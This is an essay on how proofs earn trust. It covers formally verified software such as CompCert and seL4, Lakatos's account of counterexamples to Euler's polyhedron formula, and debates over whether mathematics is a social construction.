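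CompCert's simplicity probably doesn't explain why it did well. It performs fewer optimizations than GCC, and Leroy himself calls it unremarkable as a compiler, but Yang and colleagues found that TCC, which does not optimize across statements at all, was much buggier than GCC or LLVM. Csmith could not generate floating-point arithmetic, strings or recursion, so the result is no evidence about those. Still, it is good evidence that the proof kept bugs out of the code it covered. Lipton's own blog reported the finding in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019).

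### From specification to C code

An operating-system kernel is the part of the system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe using the proof assistant Isabelle to verify a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

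The seL4 team connected the C code to its specification by refinement, a proof that one description of a system does only what a more abstract description allows. seL4 has three descriptions. The abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does, but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the team generated it automatically from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. The C code implements the same design, and programmers wrote it by hand for speed.

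To prove a refinement, one picks a relation R between abstract states σ and concrete states s, and shows that every concrete step has an abstract counterpart:

$$R(\sigma,s)\,\wedge\,(s\to s')\;\Rightarrow\;\exists\sigma'\,\big[(\sigma\to\sigma')\,\wedge\,R(\sigma',s')\big].$$

For example, a queue of waiting tasks might be a plain list in the specification and a chain of records in the C code, each pointing to the next and previous ones. R would then hold when following the pointers gives the list. Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code refines the abstract specification. As in Leroy's formula, the higher level permits anything the lower level does. It follows that the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and that no malformed request can subvert it, provided that the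 compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, as the team assumed.

Verification found 144 defects in the kernel's C code. Another 16 had come to light before it began in earnest, as students used the kernel in several projects and other programmers started adapting it to a different processor. These counts are not a fair comparison of proof and testing, because nobody had yet tested the kernel intensively. None of the 144 defects involved a flawed algorithm, because the team had already found those errors in the first refinement, which led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes fixed bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier.

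### Bugs at the edges

A distributed system is a group of cooperating computers, usually set up so that the service continues when one fails. Such systems are very hard to program correctly because messages can arrive late, twice or never. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for bugs in three systems that had machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and specifications, and ran the systems in an environment that duplicated network packets, cut disk writes short and returned spurious errors.

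The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the thin unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. In more than eight months of searching, the team found no mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. But known bugs in mature unverified systems include many protocol errors.

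Most of the shim bugs came from false assumptions about the outside world. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. If a user set a value and then changed it, a duplicate of the first message could arrive late and restore the old value. Verdi deleted its old backup of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps would lose everything in the backup. Another bug was in a function that Coq had generated from verified code. The proof did not cover memory use, and the function ran out of memory and crashed a server when another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

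Fonseca and colleagues describe the three systems as research prototypes and warn against generalizing from 16 bugs. They also concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere in the trusted base. But in both their study and the CompCert study, testers found serious bugs in unverified code within hours or months, and none in the logic that the proofs covered.

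### Can a proof be useful if nobody reads it?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that verifications would be long, although not quite as long as in their example. The seL4 proof has 200,000 lines, including libraries and some machine-generated lines, or about 23 per line of C. CompCert has about five lines of proof per line of compiler. They were wrong that such proofs would be worthless, since CompCert's proof kept bugs out of the compiler's middle end without anyone having to read it.

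The proofs were also less specific to one program than expected. Leroy's team proved once that a general method for analysing programs was correct, then used it in several compiler passes. Klein and colleagues spent 20 person-years on proof, about 9 of them on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse.

In 2009 Asperti and colleagues declared that progress in verification had largely refuted the "gloomy predictions" of 1979. They could show that people had verified large programs, but not that those programs failed less often. Yang and colleagues were later the first to test that on this scale. Asperti and colleagues' more interesting claim is that verification and social process support each other. Following MacKenzie, they say that a computer can take over certifying that a statement is true while people continue to explain why. They also think a checker is most useful while people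 are still working out a proof or a program, because it immediately shows what a small change has broken.

Klein and colleagues credit the seL4 project's progress partly to the verification team's freedom to rearrange the code in discussion with the designers. CompCert's main developer extended its proof to some of the tricky conversions between number types at the front of the compiler, partly because of critics' bug reports. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought trust depended on colleagues who asked questions and found mistakes. Both projects had such colleagues, who discussed the design, the specification and the test results, and left the computer to check the 200,000 lines of proof.

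### What it cost

CompCert took about three person-years. For seL4, Klein and colleagues report 2.2 person-years for the design and code and about 20 for the proof, 11 of them specific to that kernel. They expected a second kernel to need only 6 person-years of proof. The total would be 8 person-years, twice their estimate for building a similar kernel in the ordinary way with no assurance.

They also compare the cost of the proof with that of certifying software at a high level under the Common Criteria, an international security standard. They put certification at $10,000 per line of code, or $87 million for seL4. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives $1,000 per line on its website, or $8.7 million. The tenfold difference makes the comparison shaky, but the group puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, which would still cost less than certification at the lower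 figure as long as a person-year costs less than about $350,000.

The cost of verification was bearable for a kernel, because every other program on the machine depends on it, but would be hard to justify for Maurer's two-page program for printing cheques. Testing is also a far cheaper way to find bugs. Yang and colleagues estimate that each bug they found cost less than $1,000, although no amount of testing could have shown that they had found them all. Mathematics was no easier to formalize. Asperti and colleagues report Hales's estimate that formalizing a textbook takes a week per page.

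These prices are from around 2009, when people wrote the proofs by hand with limited help from software. Nearly all of the money paid for skilled labour. AI systems that write proofs could greatly reduce that cost, because a checker applies the same test to a proof whoever wrote it. They would save less on the specification, which somebody still has to read and agree to.

### Change

Maurer had argued that a programmer could change one part of a verified program and keep the proofs of the rest. This holds for CompCert, where a new pass needs only its own proof, as long as it connects to the existing languages. It holds less well for kernels. Klein and colleagues relied on more than 150 invariants, statements that must remain true whatever the kernel does. One is that each pointer in a list leads to the right record. They had to prove such statements for the whole kernel, since any function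 that handles pointers might break the list. A programmer who adds a new kind of data structure may therefore have to prove something about functions she has not changed.

The team had this problem too. When they published, a faster version of the kernel's most important operation was not yet in the verified code, and the version for a second processor had no proof. Wilcox, Anton and colleagues, who proved the version of Verdi that Fonseca and colleagues later tested, describe re-verification as inevitable in *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol* (2016) and organize their proof to make it less painful. Yang and colleagues add that few mainstream compiler developers have the skills to extend a verified compiler. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were therefore right that change takes a lot of work, but wrong to conclude that this makes verification hopeless.

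### Specifications

Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say their proof shows only that the code "has precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They reply that mistakes are easier to spot in the specification, because it uses simpler ideas and is about a third of the length of the C code in the same notation. The changes they made during the first refinement support this reply, since trying to prove things about a specification exposed errors in it. The team has since proved that the specification has certain security properties, which are shorter to read than the specification itself. But the seL4 project still runs performance and functional tests, partly to check code that the proof assumes is correct.

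Compilers and kernels are also favourable cases for verification. A compiler's specification is mostly the definition of two languages, which many people already know and use, whereas the French railway's 3,000 pay rates are defined only in the railway's own rules. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis could fairly say that verifying a compiler does not refute their argument about programs like the railway's.

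Even a well-understood property can be hard to specify. IronFleet's proof was supposed to establish that a group of servers behaves like one machine that handles requests one at a time. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the servers no longer recognized duplicate requests. The proof still went through because the specification did not require the servers to carry out each request only once, so a bank that used the altered system might pay the same cheque twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew this, and that their understanding of the property did not include that requirement. The mistake in Chapar was plainer. A test program was supposed to check that anyone who could see a post could also see its photo, but it checked the post twice and never checked the photo.

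Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that automates the technique they had used on IronFleet. It disables parts of a verified program, for instance by deleting a statement or blocking an update, and then reruns the proof. If the proof still succeeds, either the disabled code was unnecessary or the specification is missing something, and a person has to decide which.

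## How do proofs change when counterexamples appear?

Fonseca and colleagues looked for gaps in specifications by disabling parts of verified programs and rerunning the proofs. Mathematicians have long tested theorems in a similar way, by looking for strange objects that fit a theorem's wording and checking whether the theorem holds for them. *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, by the philosopher Lakatos (1963), is the first part of a four-part history of one theorem that was tested this way for more than a century. He wrote it as a conversation between a teacher and a class, and put the real history in footnotes, which trace many of the pupils' opinions to eminent mathematicians.

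The theorem is about polyhedra, solids with flat faces such as cubes and pyramids. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed a relation between the numbers of vertices (corners), edges and faces:

$$V-E+F=2.$$

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, so vertices minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler tested the formula on prisms, pyramids and other solids, and at first admitted that he had no strict proof. Lakatos builds his dialogue around Augustin-Louis Cauchy's later proof, from 1811.

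### Cauchy's proof

In Lakatos's version, Cauchy's idea is to flatten the polyhedron into a map and then take the map apart. For the cube, the steps are as follows.

1. Flattening. Imagine that the cube is hollow and has a skin of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a blackboard. Only a face has gone, so the count falls from 2 to 1: 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Triangulating. Draw a diagonal across each of the five remaining faces. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the count stays the same: 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
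3. Removing triangles. Take the triangles away one at a time. Some take one edge with them, and others take two edges and a vertex. The count stays the same either way. After nine removals a single triangle is left, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

Since the count was 1 at the end and changed only when the first face came off, it must have been 2 at the start.

For the proof to cover every polyhedron, each step needs a lemma. The flattening lemma is that one can always stretch a polyhedron flat after removing a face. The triangulating lemma is that every new diagonal creates a new face. The removal lemma is that triangles come away only in the two ways described. Lakatos thinks a proof is useful largely because it splits a conjecture into smaller claims like these, which gives critics more to attack. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wrote about proofs surviving their readers' scrutiny, and Lakatos describes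 in much more detail what a critical reader does.

Lakatos distinguishes local counterexamples, which refute a lemma, from global ones, which refute the theorem. One pupil points out that you can lift a triangle out of the middle of the flattened cube without taking any edge or vertex. This refutes the removal lemma, but the formula still holds for the cube, so the counterexample is only local. The teacher replies that one should remove only triangles on the boundary. The pupil then finds an order in which removing the eighth triangle, by then on the boundary, takes away two edges and no vertex, leaving two separate triangles with a count of 2. The teacher then claims only that some safe order exists. Cauchy had thought this trivial, but according to Lakatos nobody offered a proof until 1941.

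### Shapes that break the formula

Global counterexamples are more serious. These are the main ones in the dialogue, after the cube.

| Shape | V | E | F | V − E + F | What fails in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 | nothing |
| Cube with a cubical hole inside it | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 | flattening |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 | flattening |
| Two tetrahedra that touch at a vertex | 7 | 12 | 8 | 3 | flattening |
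| Cube with a smaller cube on top | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 | triangulating |
| Cylinder | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | an unstated assumption |

Simon Lhuilier published three counterexamples in 1812–13: the hollow cube, the picture frame, and the cube with a smaller cube on top. He got the idea for the hollow cube from a friend's mineral collection, in which some crystals enclosed other crystals. If you cut a face out of the outer cube, the inner cube is still a closed box and can't be spread flat. The picture frame fails because it has a tunnel through it. If you pumped it up, it would become a ring instead of a ball, and a ring with one patch missing can't be spread flat either.

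You can flatten a cube that has a smaller cube in the middle of its top. But the top face of the larger cube is now a square with a square hole in it. A diagonal from the outer boundary to the hole adds an edge without dividing the face, so the triangulating lemma is false.

### What to do with a counterexample

One of the pupils wants to surrender the theorem and its proof and start again, because a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. The teacher accepts that the theorem is in trouble but keeps the proof, because he thinks splitting a conjecture into lemmas can be worthwhile even if the conjecture is false.

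Another pupil practises what Lakatos calls monster-barring, which means denying that the awkward shape is a polyhedron. E. de Jonquières did this before the French Academy in 1890. He said that the hollow cube was two polyhedra, and that the picture frame was not one because any plane through a point in its tunnel cuts it into two separate polygons. Each new awkward shape then needs a new clause in the definition. Taken to its limit, the method defines a polyhedron as a solid for which V − E + F = 2, which makes the theorem true by definition and therefore uninformative. Lakatos found that R. Baltzer had suggested this definition in the nineteenth century.

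Monster-barring has some merit. *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (2012) describes monsters as objects that people did not have in mind when they proposed the conjecture. A pupil near the end of the dialogue argues that early geometers never meant to include solids with tunnels, and that the formula and the proof were both right for the solids they did mean. On this view, the critics changed the meaning of "polyhedron".

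Sometimes mathematicians can reinterpret a counterexample so that it fits the theorem. Johannes Kepler's "urchin" is a spiky solid with 12 faces, each a five-pointed star. Its vertices minus edges plus faces come to 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. But if you treat every visible triangle as a face, it has 32 vertices, 90 edges and 60 faces, and 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Louis Poinsot counted the urchin as an exception in 1809. By 1858 he was counting the triangles as faces, and he announced that the formula held for every polyhedron.

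Exception-barring keeps the theorem but excludes the cases where it fails, for instance by restricting it to "all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels". Nobody can be sure that the list of exceptions is complete. Lhuilier and his editor, Joseph Gergonne, believed theirs was, but they had missed the touching tetrahedra, which J. F. C. Hessel noticed twenty years later. A more cautious version claims the formula only for convex polyhedra, which have no dents. This claim is true, but it leaves out a cube with one corner pushed in, for which the formula also holds, and it does not explain what convexity has to do with the formula.

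Lakatos prefers lemma-incorporation, which means finding the lemma that the counterexample breaks and making it a condition of the theorem. The hollow cube and the frame break the flattening lemma, so the theorem now covers only "simple" polyhedra, those that one can flatten after removing a face. The cube with a smaller cube on top breaks the triangulating lemma, so every face must be "simply connected", meaning that any diagonal cuts it in two. The improved theorem, which Cauchy's proof establishes with hardly any change, is that V − E + F = 2 for simple polyhedra with simply connected faces.

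This also leads to a more general theorem. Two ordinary polyhedra have a combined count of 4. If you glue them together at one face, the two glued faces disappear and the count is 2. If you bend them and glue them at two places, four faces disappear, the count is 0, and the result is a picture frame. Each further tunnel lowers the count by another 2. A face with one hole in it raises the count by 1, because dividing it up takes one extra edge. For a solid with a connected surface, t tunnels and r such ring-shaped faces,

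$$V-E+F=2-2t+r.$$

A cube with a square tunnel drilled straight through it satisfies Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, by coincidence. The tunnel lowers the total by 2, and the two ring-shaped faces each raise it by 1. Anyone who only tested the formula on examples would have counted this cube as a success.

Different proofs also give different theorems. Gergonne replaced one face of the polyhedron with a window. If he could see all the other faces through it, the view was already a flat map, and the rest of the proof went as in Cauchy's. This works for every convex polyhedron and some others, but a badly dented solid may have no such window, even though Cauchy's rubber skin still flattens. People called both arguments proofs of Euler's theorem, although Cauchy's covers more solids.

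### How the formula kept its acceptance

Mathematicians continued to accept the formula in its original form after Lhuilier's counterexamples. A. L. Crelle claimed to prove it for all polyhedra in his textbook of 1826–27, and Hessel later submitted a paper on the exceptions to the journal Crelle edited. Jacob Steiner read Lhuilier's list and still concluded that all polyhedra satisfy the formula. In 1890 Jonquières wrote that Cauchy's proof had made this "absolutely indubitable".

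This makes it harder to defend the claim that a theorem's survival in a community is good evidence of its truth. Both the proof and the counterexamples were in print, but for decades hardly anyone compared them. Some people listed exceptions and others explained them away, but Lakatos found almost nobody who asked which step of the proof had gone wrong. The delay probably did little practical harm, since the formula was true of the solids most people used. But it suggests that criticism improves a theorem only when someone checks the proof against the counterexample.

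Lakatos's other main example, which Feferman (1981), in *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics*, finds somewhat clearer, took a similar course. In 1821 Cauchy claimed that if infinitely many continuous functions (roughly, functions whose graphs have no jumps) add up to a definite value at every point, their sum is continuous too. But Joseph Fourier had already studied the series

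$$\sin x-\tfrac12\sin 2x+\tfrac13\sin 3x-\cdots,$$

whose sum is x/2 between −π and π and then jumps. In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel pointed out such exceptions and retreated to a safe class of series. Philipp Seidel went back to the proof in 1847. Let f be the full sum, sₙ the sum of the first n terms, and Rₙ = f − sₙ the remainder. The proof depends on the identity

$$f(y)-f(x)=R_n(y)+\big[s_n(y)-s_n(x)\big]-R_n(x).$$

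To show that f has no jump at x, we have to make all three terms on the right small whenever y is near x. Cauchy assumed that a single n would work for every such y. But Fourier's series requires more and more terms as y approaches the jump. Seidel made Cauchy's assumption a condition of the theorem. This condition is now called uniform convergence, and students learn it as a basic concept, usually without hearing about the failed theorem it came from.

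### Is this how mathematics grows?

Lakatos calls his dialogue a "distilled" history and admits that the class is far ahead of the real mathematicians. The pupils question all three of Cauchy's lemmas at once, which Cauchy and many of his excellent contemporaries never thought to do. The dialogue therefore shows how the argument could have gone if everyone had been alert. The logician Feferman asks whether Lakatos means to describe what mathematicians do or to recommend how they should work, since by Lakatos's own account the method of proofs and refutations was discovered only in the 1840s.

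Feferman thinks the reconstruction also led Lakatos astray. In a later essay, Lakatos argued that Cauchy's theorem about series had been correct all along, if read using Abraham Robinson's twentieth-century theory of infinitely small numbers. Feferman replies that Robinson's theory relies on logical ideas foreign to Cauchy, and that Robinson's own reading of the theorem still required an extra assumption.

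He objects more broadly that Lakatos describes only one of the many ways mathematics develops. Group theory and linear algebra grew because people found abstract ideas that organized a lot of material, not because somebody refuted a bad proof. Lakatos's conjectures all have the form "every A is a B", but some theorems are single equations, such as 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … = π/4, and others say that something exists. Lakatos also says little about where a first proof comes from. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) agrees that changes in what mathematicians treat as central can be rational, but objects that Lakatos attributes them all to proofs and refutations.

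Feferman's best case is arithmetic. He says that criticism of proofs in number theory has never involved criticism of the basic concepts about numbers. The Grunwald episode supports him, because nobody could save the theorem by denying that 16 was a whole number. But it also fits one of Lakatos's rules, that anyone who refutes a lemma should check whether the same example refutes the theorem. Shianghao Wang refuted Grunwald's theorem soon after refuting a lemma used to prove it. Goldston and Yildirim's preprint on prime gaps fits Lakatos's account too, since Granville and Soundararajan traced a suspicious consequence back to a faulty lemma.

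Those two cases are convenient ones, recalled by people who knew how they ended. Discussions recorded as they happened would show more fairly how often mathematicians bar monsters or repair lemmas. Aberdein and Ashton point to the Polymath Project, in which many people work together to prove open conjectures, as a rich source for studying mathematical argument in large groups.

### Counterexamples and formal proof

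Feferman also argues that ordinary logic can account for Lakatos's examples. Write A(x) for "x is a polyhedron" and B(x) for "the formula holds for x". An informal proof splits the claim that every A is a B into two parts:

$$\forall x\,[A(x)\to A_i(x)]\ \text{ for each } i,\qquad \forall x\,[A_1(x)\wedge\dots\wedge A_n(x)\to B(x)].$$

A proof may argue that every A is a B because every A has certain properties. If some A is not a B, then either it lacks one of those properties, or the properties are not enough and the proof has a hidden assumption. In both cases the theorem can be repaired by adding the missing property to its hypothesis, which is the logical reason lemma-incorporation works.

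In a formal proof, a kernel has checked every one of these implications. Unless the checker is faulty or the axioms contradict one another, no counterexample to the theorem can turn up later. The formula holds for any new shape that satisfies the formal definition of a polyhedron, and any other shape is irrelevant to the theorem. Lakatos could accept this, because he was writing about informal mathematics. He complained that philosophers who identified mathematics with formal systems could not explain how it grows.

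Somebody still has to choose the definition. If the person formalizing Euler's theorem defines a polyhedron as any solid with polygonal faces, the theorem is false and she will never finish the proof. If she builds V − E + F = 2 into the definition, the proof is immediate, but the kernel will accept a worthless theorem. If she requires convexity, the theorem is true but narrower than it could be. Attempting a proof can reveal that a definition is wrong, as the seL4 team found with their specification.

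A cylinder has two circular edges, three faces and no vertices, so its count is 1. A pupil offers it as a counterexample to the improved theorem, which requires every face to be simply connected, meaning that every diagonal cuts the face in two. A diagonal joins two vertices that are not neighbours, so the cylinder's faces have no diagonals and satisfy the definition trivially. Another pupil answers that the definition had always tacitly required a face to have at least one diagonal. But a triangle has no diagonals either, so this repair would exclude the tetrahedron, the simplest polyhedron. A proof checker's kernel would not reject the narrower definition, so somebody would have to try the theorem on a tetrahedron to notice the exclusion.

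## Does agreement among mathematicians make a theorem true?

Mathematicians had to decide whether a picture frame counts as a polyhedron, since no proof could settle it. Social constructivists think mathematics depends on human communities much more deeply than this. They hold that its rules, or the objects it is about, exist only because people maintain them. Realists hold that mathematics describes something that would exist without us. Platonists are realists who believe in a separate world of timeless, non-physical objects such as numbers.

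Social constructivists defend several different positions, and despite what the name suggests, most of these do not claim that agreement makes a theorem true.

### What constructivists claim

David Bloor, a sociologist of science, draws on a puzzle from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. Suppose a woman learns to add from examples. She gives the same answers as everyone else until both numbers are over a hundred. Then she gives different ones, by some system of her own, while insisting she is carrying on as before. The examples cannot show that she is wrong, since they all involved smaller numbers. If we give her a second rule for applying the first, she can interpret that differently too.

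Bloor argues that no rule fixes its own application, and that only a community's trained habits separate correct applications from incorrect ones. He concludes that rules are institutions, so correctness in mathematics is institutional too. Ernest (2026), in *Questions for a Social Practice Philosophy of Mathematics Based on Later Wittgenstein*, quotes Bloor's remark that Wittgenstein based knowledge on agreement in action rather than in opinion. On this view, people learn to apply a rule such as addition in the same way, and the word "correct" gets its meaning from that shared practice, not from a vote on what 7 + 5 is. Bloor also wants sociologists to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes, so for him a theorem's truth is never enough to explain why people believe it.

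The mathematician Reuben Hersh is more interested in objects than in rules. His argument, which he gave in an interview with the website Edge, works by elimination:

1. Everything real is physical, mental or social.
2. Numbers are not physical, because there is no place where they are.
3. Numbers are not just thoughts in somebody's head, because two and two make four whether or not you know it.
4. So numbers are social, like money, law and religion.

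Hersh's argument depends mostly on its first premise, that only three kinds of thing exist. A Platonist will say that he has left out a fourth kind, the abstract. Hersh leaves it out because no Platonist has explained how a realm of pure abstraction could affect mathematicians. That is a serious reason to doubt Platonism, but it doesn't prove the premise.

The philosopher Julian Cole develops the comparison with money. A banknote has value because people collectively treat it as valuable, and a border exists because governments recognise it. These institutional facts are also objective, since a traveller cannot abolish a border by refusing to believe in it. Cole holds that collective recognition can bring objects into existence, and that people introduced the natural numbers and other mathematical domains in this way, mainly to represent things. He concludes that mathematical objects are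 institutional too, and he thinks this can explain why mathematics is objective, necessary and timeless.

Paul Ernest, a philosopher of mathematics education, concludes that mathematical knowledge rests on communal acceptance. He takes one premise from Wittgenstein, that mathematical statements set standards and do not describe anything, so "2 + 2 = 4" lays down what counts as a correct sum. He takes another from Lakatos, that nobody can justify every norm by a further norm, because the justifications would never end. A community can only point to the success its norms have had.

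He now concedes that once somebody has written an argument as strings of symbols, with explicit rules for replacing one string by another, the result follows with certainty. He calls this concession unusual among constructivists of his kind. On his account, people still choose the axioms, the methods of proof and the translation into symbols, and only those choices could have gone differently.

This concession fits badly with Wittgenstein's puzzle. Ernest says that the usual problems about following rules do not arise for bare symbols, because there the rule simply works. But a computer can malfunction, and we can identify a malfunction only by comparing the output with what the rule required. If the rule alone determines the correct output, Bloor's argument loses its main premise. If it doesn't, the certainty that Ernest grants to machines depends on human agreement.

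### True before anyone knew

Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematics for general readers, attacked Hersh's view in two book reviews. In 1981 he reviewed *The Mathematical Experience*, which Hersh wrote with Philip Davis, in The New York Review of Books. In 1997 he reviewed Hersh's later book, *What Is Mathematics, Really?*, and Hersh answered him almost line by line. The logician Martin Davis forwarded the exchange to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics in *I thought this exchange would interest this list* (1997).

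Gardner's main example is a meeting of dinosaurs. When two of them met two others, there were four, although no human was there to count them and the dinosaurs were too stupid to know it. So 2 + 2 = 4 was true long before any community agreed on it.

Hersh replies that number words have two uses. In "four dinosaurs" the word is an adjective, and it states a fact about the animals that holds with or without people. The number four that belongs to a number system, and that we can square or divide by, is a noun, and people created it. Logic supports him here, because "there are exactly two Fs" needs no number at all:

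$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\big[\,x\neq y\;\wedge\;\forall z\,(Fz\leftrightarrow z=x\vee z=y)\big].$$

One can write "exactly four" in the same way. It then follows by logic alone that if exactly two things are F, exactly two are G, and nothing is both, then exactly four things are F or G. This was true of the dinosaurs even if there is no such object as the number four.

Gardner's other example is harder for Hersh. In 1996 a computer search showed that the number

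$$2^{1398269}-1,$$

which has 420,921 digits, is prime. A realist says that it was prime before there were people. To say that seven pebbles are a prime number of pebbles is to say that one can't arrange them in several equal rows of more than one pebble. But there have never been that many pebbles, or that many of anything, since estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe run to only about 80 digits. The adjective has nothing to describe.

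A constructivist can still answer that people may apply their rules to times before the rules existed. We say that a dinosaur weighed eight tonnes, although nobody had defined the tonne when it was alive. In the same way, we may have made the rules of arithmetic, but we don't decide what they imply about a given number.

Gardner admits that a constructivist can talk like this, and objects only that realist language is simpler. In 1981 he had written that the choice between the two languages was a matter of convenience, and that he was a realist "for emotional reasons". Hersh did not accept this, because he wanted to know what numbers are, not which way of talking about them is easiest. But he agreed with Gardner on a more important point. Gardner described Hersh's position as the view that a formal system people have invented can imply theorems that are difficult to discover, and that these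 theorems exist outside any individual mind but not beyond the collective minds of mathematicians. Hersh answered, "Yes, precisely!"

Hersh does not think a theorem becomes true when mathematicians agree on it. People invented chess, but whether White can force a win from a given position does not depend on what chess players believe. Nobody in 1995 had agreed that Gardner's number was prime, but on Hersh's account, the rules people had already adopted implied that it was.

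Realists go further and hold that there would be facts about primes even if nobody had adopted any rules of arithmetic. The philosopher Charles Peirce, whom Gardner quotes, called himself "a Scholastic realist of a somewhat extreme stripe" and wrote that mathematics always deals with a Platonic world of pure forms. The mathematician G. H. Hardy believed that theorems are notes of our observations of a reality outside us. Realism gives the simplest account of Gardner's prime, but it has to explain how anyone finds out about objects that have no location and no effects. It also has odd consequences. A reviewer of Hersh's book for the Mathematical Association of America doubts whether it makes sense to say that Galois groups, objects from nineteenth-century algebra, existed in Euclid's time.

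In an online post with the same title as his book *What is mathematics, really?*, Hersh granted that calling mathematics social raises difficult questions, but he thought they were more likely to be answered than the questions facing any other view.

### Agreeing on something false

Mathematicians can also agree and be wrong, as they were about Grunwald's theorem and Kempe's proof. We describe what happened in the Princeton seminar in 1948 as a discovery, not just a change of mind, which seems to presuppose a standard other than the community's opinion.

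Hersh (2006) comes closest to denying this when he distinguishes two meanings of "proof" in *18 Unconventional Essays on the Nature of Mathematics*, a collection he edited. For logicians, a proof is a sequence of formal statements. For everyone else, it is "an argument accepted as conclusive by the present-day mathematical community". By the second meaning, Kempe's argument was a proof in 1880 but had stopped being one by 1891. Hersh says he wants to clarify the second meaning, not to justify it, and he lists several assumptions behind it. One is that arguments accepted by the leading authorities will very probably stay accepted for a long time. The obvious reason they would is that most of them are correct.

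The best constructivist reply is that the community's rules set the standard, and the community can misapply them. Everyone in Artin's seminar accepted the algebra that factorises x⁸ − 16. That algebra contradicted Grunwald's theorem, so the theorem was wrong by standards the seminar already held. Ernest can give this reply too, since he bases acceptance on whether a proof meets the norms of the practice, and people can be mistaken about that. I think the reply explains the case correctly, but a constructivist who gives it abandons the claim that agreement about a theorem makes it true.

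A constructivist could say instead that truth is whatever mathematicians would agree on after checking for as long as they liked. But we would still need to explain why the checking would lead to one answer rather than another.

Bloor's view has the most trouble explaining error. Suppose everybody always added the same two large numbers wrongly in the same way, and nobody was ever inclined to correct it. If a community's habits are the only standard, it is hard to see what makes the answer wrong. Bloor could reply that no such case has turned up, since somebody caught every error we know of. That is fair, but it doesn't rule out errors that nobody catches, and most mathematicians would say these are possible.

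### Fitting the physical world

Gardner also asks why mathematics describes nature so well if it is a human institution like religion or art. Planets move in ellipses, for example, and the physicist Eugene Wigner called mathematics unreasonably effective in physics.

Constructivists answer that people made mathematics to fit the world. Ernest notes that counting words are probably tens of thousands of years old and that any formal theory of number has to respect them, for instance by making one plus two equal three. Gardner himself says that our minds create mathematical objects because we evolved in a mathematically ordered world, and Hersh emphasizes the word "create".

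This explains arithmetic and simple geometry quite well. It explains relativity and quantum mechanics less well, since they use mathematics far from anything people count or measure in daily life. Hersh says only that the parts of the cosmos physicists study can be described mathematically, and that this does not show that the whole cosmos is mathematical. He may be right that we notice the successes, but their accuracy still needs explaining.

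Platonism does not explain it either, since objects outside space and time do not influence planets. Gardner's examples support a weaker claim, that the physical world has a structure of its own, and Hersh can accept that. Hersh also points out an inconsistency in Gardner, who argues that mathematics is real because nature contains its patterns, but then says that 2 + 2 = 4 is certain because it is "empty of empirical content". A realist who relies on physics also has little to say about the large parts of set theory that have no physical application.

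### Azzouni's puzzle

Gardner argues that if mathematics is a cultural product, different cultures ought to have very different mathematics. Yet no culture has decided that the cube of the longest side of a right-angled triangle equals the sum of the cubes of the other two. Hersh doubts that beings on other planets would share our geometry. That is hard to refute, but it does not explain why people on this planet agree so much.

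In an essay in Hersh's collection, the philosopher Jody Azzouni sympathises with the idea that mathematics is a social practice, but thinks it a very strange one. Groups differ enormously in what they eat, how they dress and what they believe about the gods. In mathematics he finds only a few differences between groups, such as Babylonian fractions and counting systems that go "one, two, many". He finds people who add differently above a hundred only in philosophy books.

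Mathematicians also treat mistakes unusually. In most practices, a mistake that enough people make becomes the new practice. "Madagascar", or an earlier form of it, once named part of the African mainland, until somebody mistook it for the name of the island that now bears it. Mathematicians make mistakes constantly, but when someone points out an old one, they throw out everything that depended on it. They all do this without being coerced, which Azzouni calls "the benign fixation of mathematical practice".

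Azzouni rejects several explanations of why mathematicians agree. Platonism would explain the agreement if people could perceive mathematical objects, but nobody can say how they would. Hersh had suggested that mathematical rules stay fixed because they have content, whereas linguistic rules only transmit it. Azzouni replies that fictional characters have content too, and they change over time. Another suggestion is that people who added oddly would lose money in trade and give up the method. But many dangerous medical and cosmetic practices have flourished for long periods, so some foolish ways of counting should at least have left a trace. Childhood training can't be the whole answer either, because children also learn cuisine and language that way, and those vary.

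Azzouni's own explanation changes with the period:

- For early counting, he suggests that people are born able to carry out step-by-step procedures in the same way, and disposed to handle small sums alike. He admits that this is speculation for neurophysiologists to test.
- From a little before Euclid until about 1900, mathematics had practical uses that discouraged people from changing successful theorems. Mathematicians also shared an unstated logic, roughly what logicians now call first-order logic, so they agreed about what followed from what.
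- Logicians made that logic explicit in the late nineteenth century, and in the twentieth mathematicians began to vary it. Any system now qualifies if a machine could in principle recognise its proofs. A new system takes its place beside the old ones, so nobody has to give anything up.

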